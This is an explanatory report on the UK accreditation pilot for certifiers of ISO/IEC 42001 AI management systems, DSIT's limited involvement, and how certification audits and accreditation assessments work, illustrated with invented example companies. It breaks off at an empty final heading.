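# The UKAS pilot for accrediting certifiers of AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42001), and DSIT's part in it

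## What it means to accredit a certifier of AI management systems

Between 2024 and 2026 the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national accreditation body, ran a pilot programme for firms, called certification bodies, that audit how organisations manage artificial intelligence. These firms wanted accreditation to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for AI management systems, published in December 2023. The pilot has ended, but UKAS still accepts applications and its operations team now manages the assessments, according to its web page *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. Accounts of the pilot often link it with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which published a roadmap on AI assurance in 2025. AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether people can trust an AI system,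 and certifying management systems is one form of it.

An organisation builds an AI management system, which consists of the policies, roles, risk assessments, controls and reviews by which it governs the AI it develops, provides or uses. A certification body audits the system and issues a certificate if it meets the standard. UKAS assesses the certification body and accredits it if its work is competent, impartial and consistent. The Department for Business and Trade's guidance page, *Accreditation*, uses a common description of this last step, "checking the checkers". UKAS does not audit the organisation itself, although its assessors may observe the certifier's staff during an audit.

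Merrow, a company invented for this example, has eighty staff in Leeds and sells software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. Employers use the ranking to decide whom to interview. One of them, a hospital group, wants to see an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before it renews its contract.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The standard is open to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI in them. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, and the text follows the same template as ISO's other management standards, such as those for quality and information security (ISO/IEC, 2023). A company already certified to one of those standards will recognise most of the headings.

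Merrow starts with its context (clause 4). It identifies itself as the developer and provider of the AI system, employers as its customers, and job applicants as the people subject to the AI system. It also sets the boundary of the management system, known as the scope. Under the leadership clause (5), its directors adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.

Most of the AI-specific work is in planning (clause 6). Merrow needs a process for assessing risks, another for treating them, and a separate AI system impact assessment, which covers consequences for individuals, groups and societies. The two kinds of assessment can reveal different problems. A risk assessment might cover the model losing accuracy as the style of CVs changes, or a customer suing. In the impact assessment, Merrow has to consider the applicant whom the model wrongly ranks near the bottom, and whether the model ranks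 people with career breaks there more often than others.

Clause 7 covers support, meaning resources, competence, communication and documents. Under clause 8, on operation, Merrow carries out the assessments and controls it planned under clause 6. Clause 9 covers performance evaluation, which consists of monitoring, internal audits and periodic management reviews. Under clause 10, the company corrects whatever has gone wrong and keeps improving the system.

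Annex A of the standard lists controls, which are measures for managing risk. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, counts thirty-eight of them under nine objectives. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for language-model applications, summarises them as covering policy, roles, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, transparency and relations with third parties. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes the annex as a reference set from which an organisation selects controls, justifying any omissions in a statement of applicability. An employer that only uses Merrow's software could reasonably leave out controls on model development, but Merrow could not.

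The standard leaves many decisions to the organisation. ISO/IEC deliberately gives no specific guidance on management processes, and the standard sets no minimum accuracy and no measure of fairness. Merrow decides how often to test its ranking model for bias and how large a gap between groups is too large. It then has to show that its choices follow from its own risk assessment and that it keeps to them.

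### The audit, the certificate and the visits afterwards

Two further standards govern how a certification body works. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of every kind of management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements specific to AI. NABCB, India's accreditation body for certifiers, has copied much of the text of both into a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Merrow's audit would follow this checklist closely.

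Merrow applies, states the scope it wants and discloses whether any consultant helped to build its management system. The certifier cannot have been that consultant. The certifier then asks Merrow whether it must withhold any relevant material, such as source code or raw data, because it is confidential. If the auditors cannot do an adequate job without the material, the audit must wait until the two sides agree on access.

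In stage 1, the auditors mostly read documents, including the AI policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, to learn how Merrow has designed its management system and whether it is ready for a fuller examination. If the impact assessment discusses employers' legal exposure at length but barely mentions applicants, the auditors report this as a concern that could count against Merrow at the next stage, and the company gets time to deal with it. They aren't allowed to tell Merrow how to fix the problem, because they would later be auditing their own advice.

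In stage 2 the auditors check whether Merrow does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch work in progress and examine records. ERM CVS's *ISO 42001 Certification*, a certifier's page for prospective clients, includes in this stage a check that the management system fits the AI systems in use. Merrow's policy requires a bias test every quarter, but the auditors find records for only three quarters out of four. This is a nonconformity, probably minor, and the certifier can grant the certificate once it has accepted Merrow's plan to correct it. If staff had routinely released new versions of the model without the approval required by Merrow's procedure, the nonconformity could well be major. The certifier would then have to verify the correction before certifying Merrow, or repeat stage 2 if it could not do so within six months. In either case, someone other than the auditors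 decides whether to certify.

The certificate names the company, its location, the standard, the certifier and the dates. It also gives the scope, which in Merrow's case might read "design, development and support of applicant-ranking software", and identifies the version of the statement of applicability on which the certification is based. It carries a notice that it does not authorise the labelling of products, so Merrow may tell customers that it has a certified management system but may not put a certification mark on the ranking tool.

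A buyer should read the scope line carefully. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* confirms that an organisation, under the standard, can be a single department of a larger one. The certifier has to ensure that the scope covers all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system concerned, so Merrow could not have its developers certified and omit the people who supply the training data. But if another team at Merrow sells a tool that scores video interviews, the company can leave that tool out of the scope, and the certificate is then no evidence about it.

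Certification runs in three-year cycles. The first surveillance audit takes place within twelve months of the certification decision, the second takes place the next year, and a recertification audit takes place in the third year, before the certificate expires. In a surveillance audit, which is narrower than the original audit, the auditors check earlier nonconformities, internal audits, complaints, changes and how the company advertises its certificate. Between visits, Merrow must promptly report anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. A new ranking model that passes through the existing procedures arguably does not need to be reported, so the auditors might first hear of it months after employers began using it.

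### What a certificate shows about the AI

Suppose Merrow's own rule is that its software should put women forward at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men. A test in March finds that it puts forward 30% of men and 21% of women, a ratio of 0.7. Merrow's staff record the failure, trace it to the training data, retrain the model and test again. An auditor reading this file may well find that Merrow conforms to the standard, since it had a process that caught the problem and dealt with it. A rival that had never tested its software would have trouble getting a certificate, even if the software's ratio were 0.95.

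So the certificate is evidence that Merrow runs a governed process for its AI, but not that the ranking model is accurate, safe or fair on any given day. The auditors may never have run the model, and they work from a sample of the records, a limitation their report has to state.

Dhiman says the standard's defining feature is that it governs an organisation's processes and not the marketing of a specific system. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) make the same point about robots and vehicles in *CEDAR-42001*, and tried to measure the gap between conformity and maturity. They built an audit record for a fictional fleet of autonomous vehicles and scored each practice on both. About 90% of the entries conformed, but only 34% of the conforming ones reached the category the researchers called high assurance. Because the fleet is fictional and the share ranged from 22% to 46% under other scoring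 rules, the result illustrates that practices can conform without being mature, but does not estimate how often this happens in real companies.

A certificate also does not establish that the company is obeying the law. ISO/IEC 17021-1, as reproduced by NABCB, states that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". For companies selling into the European Union, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) warns that certification does not automatically mean compliance with the EU's AI Act, which regulates individual systems.

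A certificate is still useful. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, consider a hypothetical maker of diagnostic software and conclude that a certificate would satisfy a German distributor's contractual demand for mature governance and shorten some of the work under the AI Act. It could also serve as evidence of due care in a negligence claim, but it would not replace the independent assessment of the product that European law requires. A company obliged to look for bias also seems more likely to find it, though there has been little time to check this. *LAAF* dates the start of accredited certification to 2024–2025 and describes even the evidence on adoption as thin.

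### If the certifier has no accreditation

Merrow could lawfully have bought its certificate from a firm that UKAS has never assessed. The Department for Business and Trade describes accreditation as the government's recommended way to demonstrate competence, and acknowledges that a growing number of organisations offer certification without it. But a firm that falsely suggests it is accredited may commit an offence under regulations on misleading marketing.

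The two certificates might look much alike, and the unaccredited auditors might be excellent, but the hospital group would have no outside assurance of that. Nobody independent would have checked whether the auditors understand machine learning, whether their firm had advised Merrow on the system it then approved, or whether anyone had reviewed their conclusions. The group could check these things itself, at some expense, or take the certificate on trust. If its tender had specified accredited certification, Merrow's certificate would not qualify. UKAS (2022) advises buyers to state that condition at the outset because similar unaccredited services exist.

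UKAS also tells businesses, in a brochure on certification bodies, that accredited certification helps to show due diligence in a legal dispute and reduces repeat audits. These claims are reasonable, though UKAS depends on accreditation fees for income. A more concrete benefit is that customers can verify accredited management system certificates on CertCheck, an online service UKAS launched in June 2022. In *Buyer beware!*, UKAS reports that it has since learned of several counterfeits and false claims of accreditation.

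Accreditation for one standard does not extend to another. British law defines accreditation as formal recognition that a body is competent to carry out "a specific conformity assessment activity", in the wording quoted by the Department for Business and Trade's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) with UKAS. A certifier might have had UKAS accreditation for information security for twenty years and still have none for ISO/IEC 42001, so the hospital needs to check for that standard by name.

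### UKAS's legal position and recognition abroad

The government created UKAS in 1995 by merging several public and private bodies. It is a private, not-for-profit company limited by guarantee. *The Accreditation Regulations 2009* appointed it as the national accreditation body from January 2010, allowed it to charge fees that cover its costs and gave certifiers a right of appeal against its decisions. A British certifier need not seek accreditation, but one that wants it for the UK market has to go to UKAS, and the government recognises no other accreditation of UK bodies. The Department for Business and Trade, not DSIT, sponsors UKAS.

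UKAS has to meet a standard too, ISO/IEC 17011, and accreditation bodies from other countries periodically evaluate whether it does. Accreditation bodies that pass these peer evaluations sign a mutual recognition arrangement, in which they agree to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. A certifier therefore does not need a separate accreditation in every country where its clients do business.

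Until the end of 2025, two international organisations ran these recognition arrangements. The International Accreditation Forum's field included management system certification, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation covered laboratories and related work. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over from both on 1 January 2026. It brings together accreditation bodies and other interested parties from 142 countries, and has one recognition arrangement in place of the previous two, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*. UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* says that accreditations issued under the old arrangements remain valid during the transition.

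UKAS sums up the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere", which overstates it a little. If Merrow wins a customer in Munich, that customer has good reason to give a certificate backed by UKAS the same weight as one backed by the German accreditation body. But the arrangement binds only the accreditation bodies that signed it, so the customer can still ask for more. Governments also keep some discretion. Where Britain has a mutual recognition agreement with another country, the Department for Business and Trade undertakes only to consider, where appropriate, recognising certificates from certifiers accredited by UKAS's foreign counterparts.

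## How the pilot ran from 2024 to 2026, and what DSIT did

### Why UKAS runs pilots

When ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, UKAS already had plenty of experience assessing certifiers. It accredited 121 certifiers of management systems in the year to March 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2024), and its assessors were used to judging whether such firms are impartial and run their audits properly. But AI was new to them, and UKAS had not decided what they would need to know about it, how they should examine a certifier's work in the field, or how certificates should describe their scope.

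UKAS runs pilot accreditation projects for standards to which nobody has yet applied accredited assessment, according to its *Unlock new opportunities with accredited certification*. It checks whether accreditation suits the standard, then develops a proportionate way to assess certifiers, with help from certifiers that volunteer. The volunteers need clients because UKAS has to see real audits, so they start auditing before they can offer the accredited certificate that some of those clients want.

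UKAS routinely runs pilots. In 2025 it sought volunteers for another one, on innovation management, compliance management and quality in construction, with the same deadline and nearly the same questions as its second call for the AI pilot. In its 2024 report, UKAS counted more than forty active development projects, in fields as different as age verification and sexual assault referral centres.

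### From the first call to the close

The first call for ISO/IEC 42001, with replies due by 31 March 2024, did not commit UKAS to a pilot. UKAS wanted to gauge demand and decide how much priority to give the work. It asked each certifier for five pieces of information:

- how many clients it had, or expected to have, for the standard
- where it would issue accredited certificates
- how many unaccredited certificates it had already issued, and in which countries
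- when its clients would be ready for stage 1 and stage 2 audits
- how it defined the scope of a certification, with example certificates

If Merrow had not yet put its management system into practice, UKAS could not watch a certifier carry out a stage 2 audit there. The question about unaccredited certificates suggests that UKAS expected some certifiers to be selling them already, within months of the standard's publication. UKAS also warned that participants in any pilot would pay a development fee on top of its normal assessment fees, but did not say how much.

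The earliest count of applicants is six, from *UKAS advances AI certification accreditation*, a notice dated 23 July 2024 from BMTA, a trade association for measurement and testing. UKAS's undated *Pilot accreditation update* is almost identical but gives the number as eight. Eight is probably the later figure, since the count is likely to have grown over time. According to both, UKAS was still writing the competence criteria for its assessment teams, was comparing its approach with that of accreditation bodies abroad, and planned to begin assessments that autumn. UKAS also said that ISO/IEC 42006, then unfinished, might affect the timetable.

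UKAS's updates do not give the date assessments began. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) still lists AI management systems among active development projects.

Certifiers that had missed the first round got another chance in 2025. UKAS's *Second call for expression of interest* set a 30 June deadline for replies and repeated the five questions. It did not mention a development fee, so it is unclear whether later applicants paid one. UKAS then kept applications open until 30 September.

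In September 2025, with that deadline still ahead, UKAS named a first tranche of seven certification bodies that were nearing completion:

- Alcumus ISOQAR
- BSI Assurance UK
- Intertek Certification
- LRQA
- NQA Certification
- Schellman Compliance
- TUV UK

Twelve more organisations were pursuing applications in a second tranche. UKAS did not name them.

The updates do not explain why there were eight applicants in 2024 but only seven firms in the first tranche. One applicant may have withdrawn, or fallen behind and joined the second tranche. UKAS never published the names of the eight, so the seven may not all have been among them.

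It is also unclear when the pilot ended. It was still running in September 2025. According to BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026), dated 27 January, UKAS assessed BSI "during and after a pilot programme", and UKAS used almost the same words in its own announcement. The pilot therefore most likely ended between October 2025 and January 2026. But the phrase may refer only to BSI's part in the pilot, and UKAS could have continued to treat the second tranche as pilot participants for some months. The pilot had ended by 9 July 2026, because by then UKAS had announced on its project page that it was over and that UKAS's operations team had taken charge of assessments.

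### What the documents show about DSIT

DSIT encouraged accreditation in general terms and mentioned the pilot in a policy paper. No known document shows that DSIT paid for the pilot, signed an agreement with UKAS about it or helped manage it.

The encouragement came in an interview in UKAS's 2024 annual report with Emily Campbell-Ratcliffe, head of assurance at DSIT's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. She called accredited conformity assessment "essential for decision-making and risk management". Asked how UKAS and DSIT could work together, she suggested that they keep promoting standards and measurement techniques, and that government and UKAS improve training for practitioners. She did not mention the pilot or ISO/IEC 42001, although the same report lists AI management systems among UKAS's projects. If DSIT had been a partner in the pilot, her answer about working together would have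 been the obvious place to mention it.

DSIT published the policy paper, *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, on 3 September 2025. In it, DSIT writes that UKAS "is currently piloting accreditation" for certifiers of AI management systems, and cites UKAS's *Pilot accreditation update* in a footnote. That page still gave the number of applicants as eight and said assessments would start in the autumn, so its information was probably about a year old. The roadmap records that DSIT awarded over £500,000 through its Fairness Innovation Challenge for new ways to audit AI systems for bias. It also announces an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, but DSIT claims no comparable part in the pilot.

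UKAS did not claim DSIT's backing either. In its September 2025 update, UKAS welcomed the roadmap and described the pilot as its own "global project". A government sponsor would have helped UKAS recruit certifiers, so it had good reason to name one. The only pilot-specific money in its announcements is the development fee, which the certifiers were to pay.

A DSIT official could still have advised on the pilot informally, without anyone publishing the fact. UKAS regularly takes advice from a policy forum of some 65 organisations, including government bodies, and in 2023 the forum discussed how accreditation and standards could support the safe use of AI. But the evidence does not support calling the pilot a DSIT project or a joint one.

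UKAS's formal relationship was with the Department for Business and Trade, whose Office for Product Safety and Standards led on accreditation policy. Craig Watson, a deputy director at the office, says in UKAS's 2024 report that the memorandum of understanding dates from UKAS's creation in 1995 and was last revised in September 2023. The office also agrees priorities with UKAS. Watson's examples for 2023–24 are trade barriers, digitalisation and preparing for the findings of the Grenfell Tower fire inquiry. They do not include AI management systems, so there is no sign that this department commissioned the pilot either.

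### Why DSIT put accreditation behind professional certification

DSIT wrote the roadmap because buyers of AI assurance had trouble telling good providers from bad ones. It counted over 524 companies in the British market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

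Suppose Merrow hires an outside firm to test its ranking model for bias. The UK government roadmap sets out three ways for someone independent to vouch for the work. A professional body could certify or register the person who runs the test, a certifier could put a quality mark on the testing procedure, or UKAS could accredit the firm.

DSIT thought certifying people had the most potential in the near term. It would let firms show that their staff had the right skills, and give newcomers a recognised way into the field. The UK Cyber Security Council had already built something similar for cybersecurity. But DSIT judged it premature to set up a regulated profession at once, because training was patchy and nobody had settled which jobs the profession would include. It proposed starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. A certification or registration scheme would come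 later, perhaps beginning with AI auditors, whose work was relatively mature.

A quality mark for procedures faced more obstacles. Standards for bias audits and performance tests existed, but few organisations had adopted them. Certification can also be slow and expensive. DSIT pointed to the Common Criteria, a scheme for cybersecurity products, where approval took six months to a year on average and the cost put many firms off. Assurance firms often combine several procedures to suit a client, which makes it harder to decide what the mark would cover. A mark might also suggest that experts agree on the best way to test for bias when they do not.

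DSIT had doubts about accreditation because the market was so varied. Testing models for bias and auditing governance are such different work that general requirements for both would be hard to write. There were also few standards that an accredited firm could certify anyone against. DSIT expected this to limit the effect of accreditation in the short term, but saw longer-term advantages, including credibility with buyers and access to foreign markets.

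One passage is hard to reconcile with that ranking. DSIT writes that, in the near term, the most practical way to raise standards among assurance firms may be to have accredited certifiers check their management systems. It seems to mean that an assurance firm would get its own management system certified to show that it works consistently. DSIT gives the UKAS pilot as an example, but the pilot was for firms that issue certificates to others. Accreditation under the pilot would assure Merrow that a certifier can audit its governance of AI, but not that the bias testers are any good, so DSIT was right to call the scope of such efforts limited.

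### UKAS's case for accreditation

UKAS in effect replied within the month, with a September 2025 update that it presented as progress "in line with" the roadmap. It argued that accreditation would bring quality, consistency and credibility to the market the government wanted to build. It also said that it "plays a vital role in implementing" the roadmap through its work on ISO/IEC 42001.

That last claim is too strong. UKAS issued its first call about a year and a half before the roadmap was published, and none of the actions DSIT committed to concerns accreditation. UKAS had its own reasons to emphasise the connection. Its 2024 objectives included a closer relationship with government and a reputation for solving government's problems, and it had identified AI as a growth area.

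UKAS had a better argument on the substance. DSIT complained that usable standards were scarce, but ISO/IEC 42001 was one, and seven certifiers were close to accreditation for it. The AI assurance profession did not yet have a code of ethics or an agreed list of skills, so accreditation was much closer to being available for a buyer who wanted an independent check on an AI management system soon.

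The two approaches can also work together, because UKAS accredits bodies that certify individuals as well as those that certify organisations. DSIT had noted in the roadmap that no UKAS-accredited organisation certified competence in AI assurance. That changed on 18 August 2026, when UKAS accredited PECB (2026), a certification company, to certify people who implement and audit AI management systems. PECB describes itself as the first body in the world to hold this UKAS accreditation. Its certificates are separate from the professional scheme DSIT had in mind.

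### The consortium of June 2026

DSIT's main step towards a profession was the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, launched in June 2026. DSIT convened it, and BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* names UKAS as a founding member. The others are:

- BCS itself
- the British Standards Institution (BSI)
- the National Physical Laboratory, which is responsible for measurement standards
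- the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation
- the Chartered Quality Institute
- two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and Wendy Hall

Unlike in the pilot, there is a documented arrangement here that includes both DSIT and UKAS. It began months after UKAS announced its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and its purpose differs from the pilot's. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the members should produce in the first year: a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, a description of the information that assurance providers need from their clients, and recommendations on data standards and the future of the profession. The list does not include running or supervising accreditation.

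UKAS is one of several members of the consortium. Its chief executive, Matt Gantley, said in the launch announcement that it would help to shape approaches to standards, competencies and international interoperability. He did not mention the pilot. The consortium's work could still affect accredited certifiers. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK, the technology trade association that leads the consortium's industry advisory group, names AI auditing as the likely starting point for professional certification. Certifiers of AI management systems employ such auditors and might one day use the qualification as evidence of the auditors' competence.

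### After the change of government

Six weeks later, on 20 July 2026, Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. Labour remained in power, but Downing Street confirmed the same day that the science department, which had convened the consortium, would no longer exist as a separate department, according to Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026).

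A UK government fact sheet published two days later, *Machinery of Government changes*, lists where much of DSIT's work went. Responsibility for AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office. The Department for Business and Trade took on science and innovation and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The fact sheet does not mention AI assurance. When Claire Penketh, head of policy development at BCS, wrote about the reshuffle in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, she was still waiting to hear which department would be responsible for the consortium.

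The work probably continued through the summer of 2026, but no department had been confirmed as responsible for it and its funding was behind schedule. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who had announced the consortium, kept the AI brief and now attends cabinet. *One year on*, the trade association techUK's notice for an event on 28 September 2026, describes work on the code, the skills framework and information access as under way. But techUK had posted the notice by 27 July, a week after the reshuffle, and it still names DSIT as the consortium's supporter. It also describes the Innovation Fund as not yet open, although the roadmap had promised a first round in spring 2026.

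UKAS's position is more secure. Its appointment comes from the 2009 regulations, and the department that held the memorandum of understanding has changed its name and grown but presumably still holds it. A certifier accredited through the pilot would have no reason to worry about DSIT's abolition.

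## How UKAS assessed the certification bodies

UKAS has published little about how it assessed each firm in the pilot. It has confirmed in announcements that certifiers applied, that its assessors watched audits of real clients, and that it examined the technical capability and management system of BSI, the first firm to receive accreditation. The best guides to the remaining steps are UKAS's general procedure and the international rules for accreditation.

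Suppose Merrow's certifier is Calder, another invented company, which already has UKAS accreditation for information security and now wants it for ISO/IEC 42001.

### From application to accreditation

Calder would apply for what UKAS calls an extension to scope. In the year to March 2025, UKAS granted 1,151 extensions of all kinds and 134 accreditations to new organisations. Applicants to the pilot had also answered UKAS's questions about their clients, certificates and plans.

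The document review comes next. UKAS has not described this step for the pilot, but the form that NABCB uses in India gives a good idea of what it involves. Beside each clause of the standards, the certifier notes where its own procedures deal with the requirement, and the assessors record whether they agree. UKAS asks for similar evidence elsewhere. When a revised asset management standard came out in 2024, certifiers had to show that they understood it and had trained and authorised the relevant staff, according to UKAS's *Technical Bulletin* (2024).

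UKAS's assessors then normally visit the certifier's office, where they interview staff and read files from past audits. They might ask Calder why it allowed the number of days it did for Merrow's audit, or whether the person who approved the certificate had understood the auditors' report. This too is general procedure, although UKAS's examination of BSI's management system probably included something similar.

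The witnessed assessment, in which UKAS watches the certifier's auditors audit a client, is the best-documented step of the pilot. In September 2025 UKAS reported that it was witnessing audits in the UK, the United States, China and India. It did not say how many audits it had watched, or which certifiers it had watched in each country. Witnessing audits abroad made sense because many applicants operate internationally, and a firm that audits well in London may have less experienced staff elsewhere.

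Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, Calder has to warn its clients that they may need to accommodate such observers, and Merrow has to agree to the visit beforehand. The observer must not interfere. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, which took part in the pilot, describes a first visit that usually lasts two days and includes a review with top management and work on the impact and life cycle of the client's AI systems. If a Merrow manager says that the latest bias test went well and Calder's auditors move on without asking for the results, the UKAS assessor can see the lapse, which would be much harder to spot in a written report.

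UKAS presents shortcomings to the certifier as findings, and the certifier must correct some of them. Georgia Alsop, UKAS's deputy chief executive, describes an online portal through which certifiers submit evidence and respond. UKAS might also want to watch another audit. In the asset management case, it allowed three months for corrections, further assessment and its own decisions, from the last assessments at the end of April 2025 to the final deadline at the end of July. It has given no equivalent figures for the AI pilot.

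Under ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, someone who did not carry out the assessment must make the accreditation decision. The same rule applies to Calder when it decides whether to certify Merrow. If the decision is favourable, UKAS publishes a schedule of accreditation, which lists what the certifier is accredited to do. Alsop wrote that UKAS planned to move all schedules to a digital format in March 2026, with standard terms and a permanent web address for each. A hospital checking Calder could then look for ISO/IEC 42001 on the current schedule, and consult older versions to see what Calder's accreditation covered at an earlier date.

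### What the standards require of a certifier

Calder already has to meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies, for its information security work. In a late draft of ISO/IEC 42006, ISO (2025) explained that AI needed more than this because an AI management system combines risk, data protection, data quality, security, ethics and the validation of algorithms, and one person may well not have all the skills needed to audit it.

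ISO/IEC 17021-1 bans certifiers from consulting and normally bars an auditor who has personally advised Merrow from auditing it for two years. The certifier must also identify threats to its impartiality, including financial pressure, and consult interested parties such as its clients' customers or regulators. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier also may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, so Calder could not act as Merrow's external data protection officer. Calder may teach a public course that Merrow's staff attend, if the content is generic, but it may not carry out Merrow's internal audits, even if they are called something else. Calder also needs insurance, or equivalent cover, in proportion to its clients' turnover.

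ISO/IEC 17021-1 leaves each certifier to set its own competence criteria for auditors. ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimums. Each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI
- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing, or three full management system audits, within the past five years

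One year is a modest requirement, since work "related to AI" could range from building models to managing a chatbot supplier. The team's combined knowledge has to make up for this. Between them, Calder's auditors must know the relevant AI techniques, all the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, the legal obligations that apply to AI, and how to assess bias and data quality. They must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to the part of the management system that failed. If rejected applicants had complained about Merrow's rankings, for example, the team would need to work out whether the cause was a missing test, poor training data or a decision to ignore the results. Calder can bring in a technical expert to advise the auditors, but the expert cannot act as an auditor.

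The people who review the audit report need the same background as the auditors. The person who makes the final decision can know less about AI, as long as someone else has reviewed the report. The reviewer is important because a decision-maker with only general knowledge may not notice that the auditors asked the wrong questions.

The standards also regulate the length of audits. Certifiers compete on price, which gives them a reason to shorten audits. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a documented method and a recorded justification for the time allowed. ISO/IEC 42006 adds an annex on audit time, which the contents pages from ISO (2025) list as normative, meaning that certifiers have to follow it. ISO (2025) sells the full text for 159 Swiss francs, but Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide for companies preparing for an audit, includes a table of baseline figures that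 it attributes to the standard.

The calculation starts with the number of people whose work affects the AI management system. Of Merrow's eighty staff, suppose 24 work on the ranking software full time and six spend half their time on it, which adds three. Contractors do the work of another two full-time staff. The total is 29. These are the auditor days in Sensiba's table for that headcount and for the next band down:

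| Merrow's role | 16–25 people | 26–45 people |
|---|---|---|
| AI producer | 7 | 8.5 |
| AI developer or provider | 4.5 | 6 |
| Multiple roles | 9.5 | 11.5 |

Merrow designs, develops, tests and deploys its own software, so it best fits Sensiba's definition of a producer. The baseline is 8.5 days, or a little over four days each for two auditors. Leaving out the contractors and part-time contributors would put Merrow in the lower band and cut the baseline by a day and a half. The choice of role matters more, because with the same 29 people the baseline could be as low as 6 days or as high as 11.5. An assessor reading Calder's files would therefore have good reason to check both the headcount and the role.

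The AIQI Consortium notes that audit time can differ from the baseline depending on how complex and mature the management system is, and on the client's experience with other standards. Calder would also have to add time to evaluate corrections if its auditors found nonconformities.

Calder has to check that the scope leaves out no significant process, and that Merrow's risk assessment extends to the boundary of the certified activities and covers services that cross it. If Merrow runs its model on another company's servers, the risk assessment must include that dependence even though the servers are outside the scope. The audit programme must also identify the client's role, such as producer, provider or customer, because a company that builds a model has different responsibilities from one that buys it.

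### Starting before ISO/IEC 42006 was ready

ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025. By that September, seven certifiers were close to finishing the pilot, so UKAS had probably done much of their assessment before the standard was published.

UKAS therefore had to judge for itself some matters that ISO/IEC 42006 would later cover. One certifier might have required its auditors to have five years' experience in machine learning and another only a short course, and UKAS would have had to judge whether each requirement was good enough. UKAS said in 2024 that it also had to set competence criteria for its own assessment teams. ISO/IEC 42006 would not have provided these, because its minimum requirements apply to certifiers' staff.

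Drafts of ISO/IEC 42006 could have helped UKAS, but it has not said whether it used them. The January 2025 draft already had the ban on related consulting and the insurance rule in almost their final form. Using a draft carried some risk because the text was still changing; the tracked changes in that draft show, for instance, that a template for certificates had gone from compulsory to optional. UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page written while the standard was in development, said that it would help accreditation bodies judge competence consistently and make certificates comparable. Certificates issued before the standard was published presumably offered less assurance on both points.

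It is unclear how UKAS moved the participants to the published standard. UKAS's *Technical Bulletin* (2024) set out a gap analysis and a timetable for a similar change in information security. The new information security standard came out on 1 March 2024. UKAS was ready to assess certifiers against it two months later and planned to finish moving them all by 31 July 2025. There is no known bulletin of this kind for ISO/IEC 42006. UKAS may not have needed one, since the participants had no existing accreditation to convert and UKAS could check the extra requirements before accrediting them.

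UKAS's announcements do not establish how fully it had checked BSI against the newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006. When UKAS accredited BSI, it mentioned ISO/IEC 17021-1 but not ISO/IEC 42006. Its later project page lists both, so UKAS will probably use both to assess new applicants.

Under ISO/IEC 42006, an auditor who leads a team must have taken part in audits supervised by someone who has already conducted at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Few people could have met that condition at first, so the standard lets certifiers count three information security audits instead until the end of 2027, two years after the year of publication. Calder could use this rule to get started, but its team leader might then have little experience of auditing AI.

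### Where UKAS got its expertise

UKAS formed a technical advisory committee for the pilot to define "what good looks like" in the certification of AI management systems. It did not name the members when it announced the committee, and no public version of their conclusions is known. UKAS also hired specialists under contract, as it normally does. Across all its fields, it had 252 lead assessors, 560 technical assessors and 356 technical experts in the year to March 2025. It was still inviting technical experts to come forward in September 2025, which suggests it had not found as many as it wanted.

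The AIQI Consortium was another source of advice. UKAS leads it with the TIC Council, a trade association for testing, inspection and certification companies, and launched it in the year to March 2025. Its members include accreditation bodies, certifiers, standards organisations and research institutes. Its chair, Adam Leon Smith, is also one of the independent experts in the consortium DSIT convened in 2026. Certifiers' advice was useful to UKAS because they know the practical problems of auditing AI, but they also have an interest in requirements that are cheap to meet. The separate technical committee could have counterbalanced that interest if its members were independent of the applicants.

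The AIQI Consortium's work includes skills frameworks for AI assessors and free training. More than 3,500 people had taken its course on ISO/IEC 42001 by the time of UKAS's 2025 report. It later produced the *ISO/IEC 42006 Course*, which covers the rules for certifiers and is hosted by UKAS. Accreditation bodies from the Netherlands, Australia, Israel and Canada contributed to or reviewed this course. Such contact, like UKAS's earlier comparisons with its foreign counterparts, matters because accreditation bodies would struggle to defend recognising one another's decisions if one accepted auditors whom another would reject.

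### What UKAS and the participants have reported

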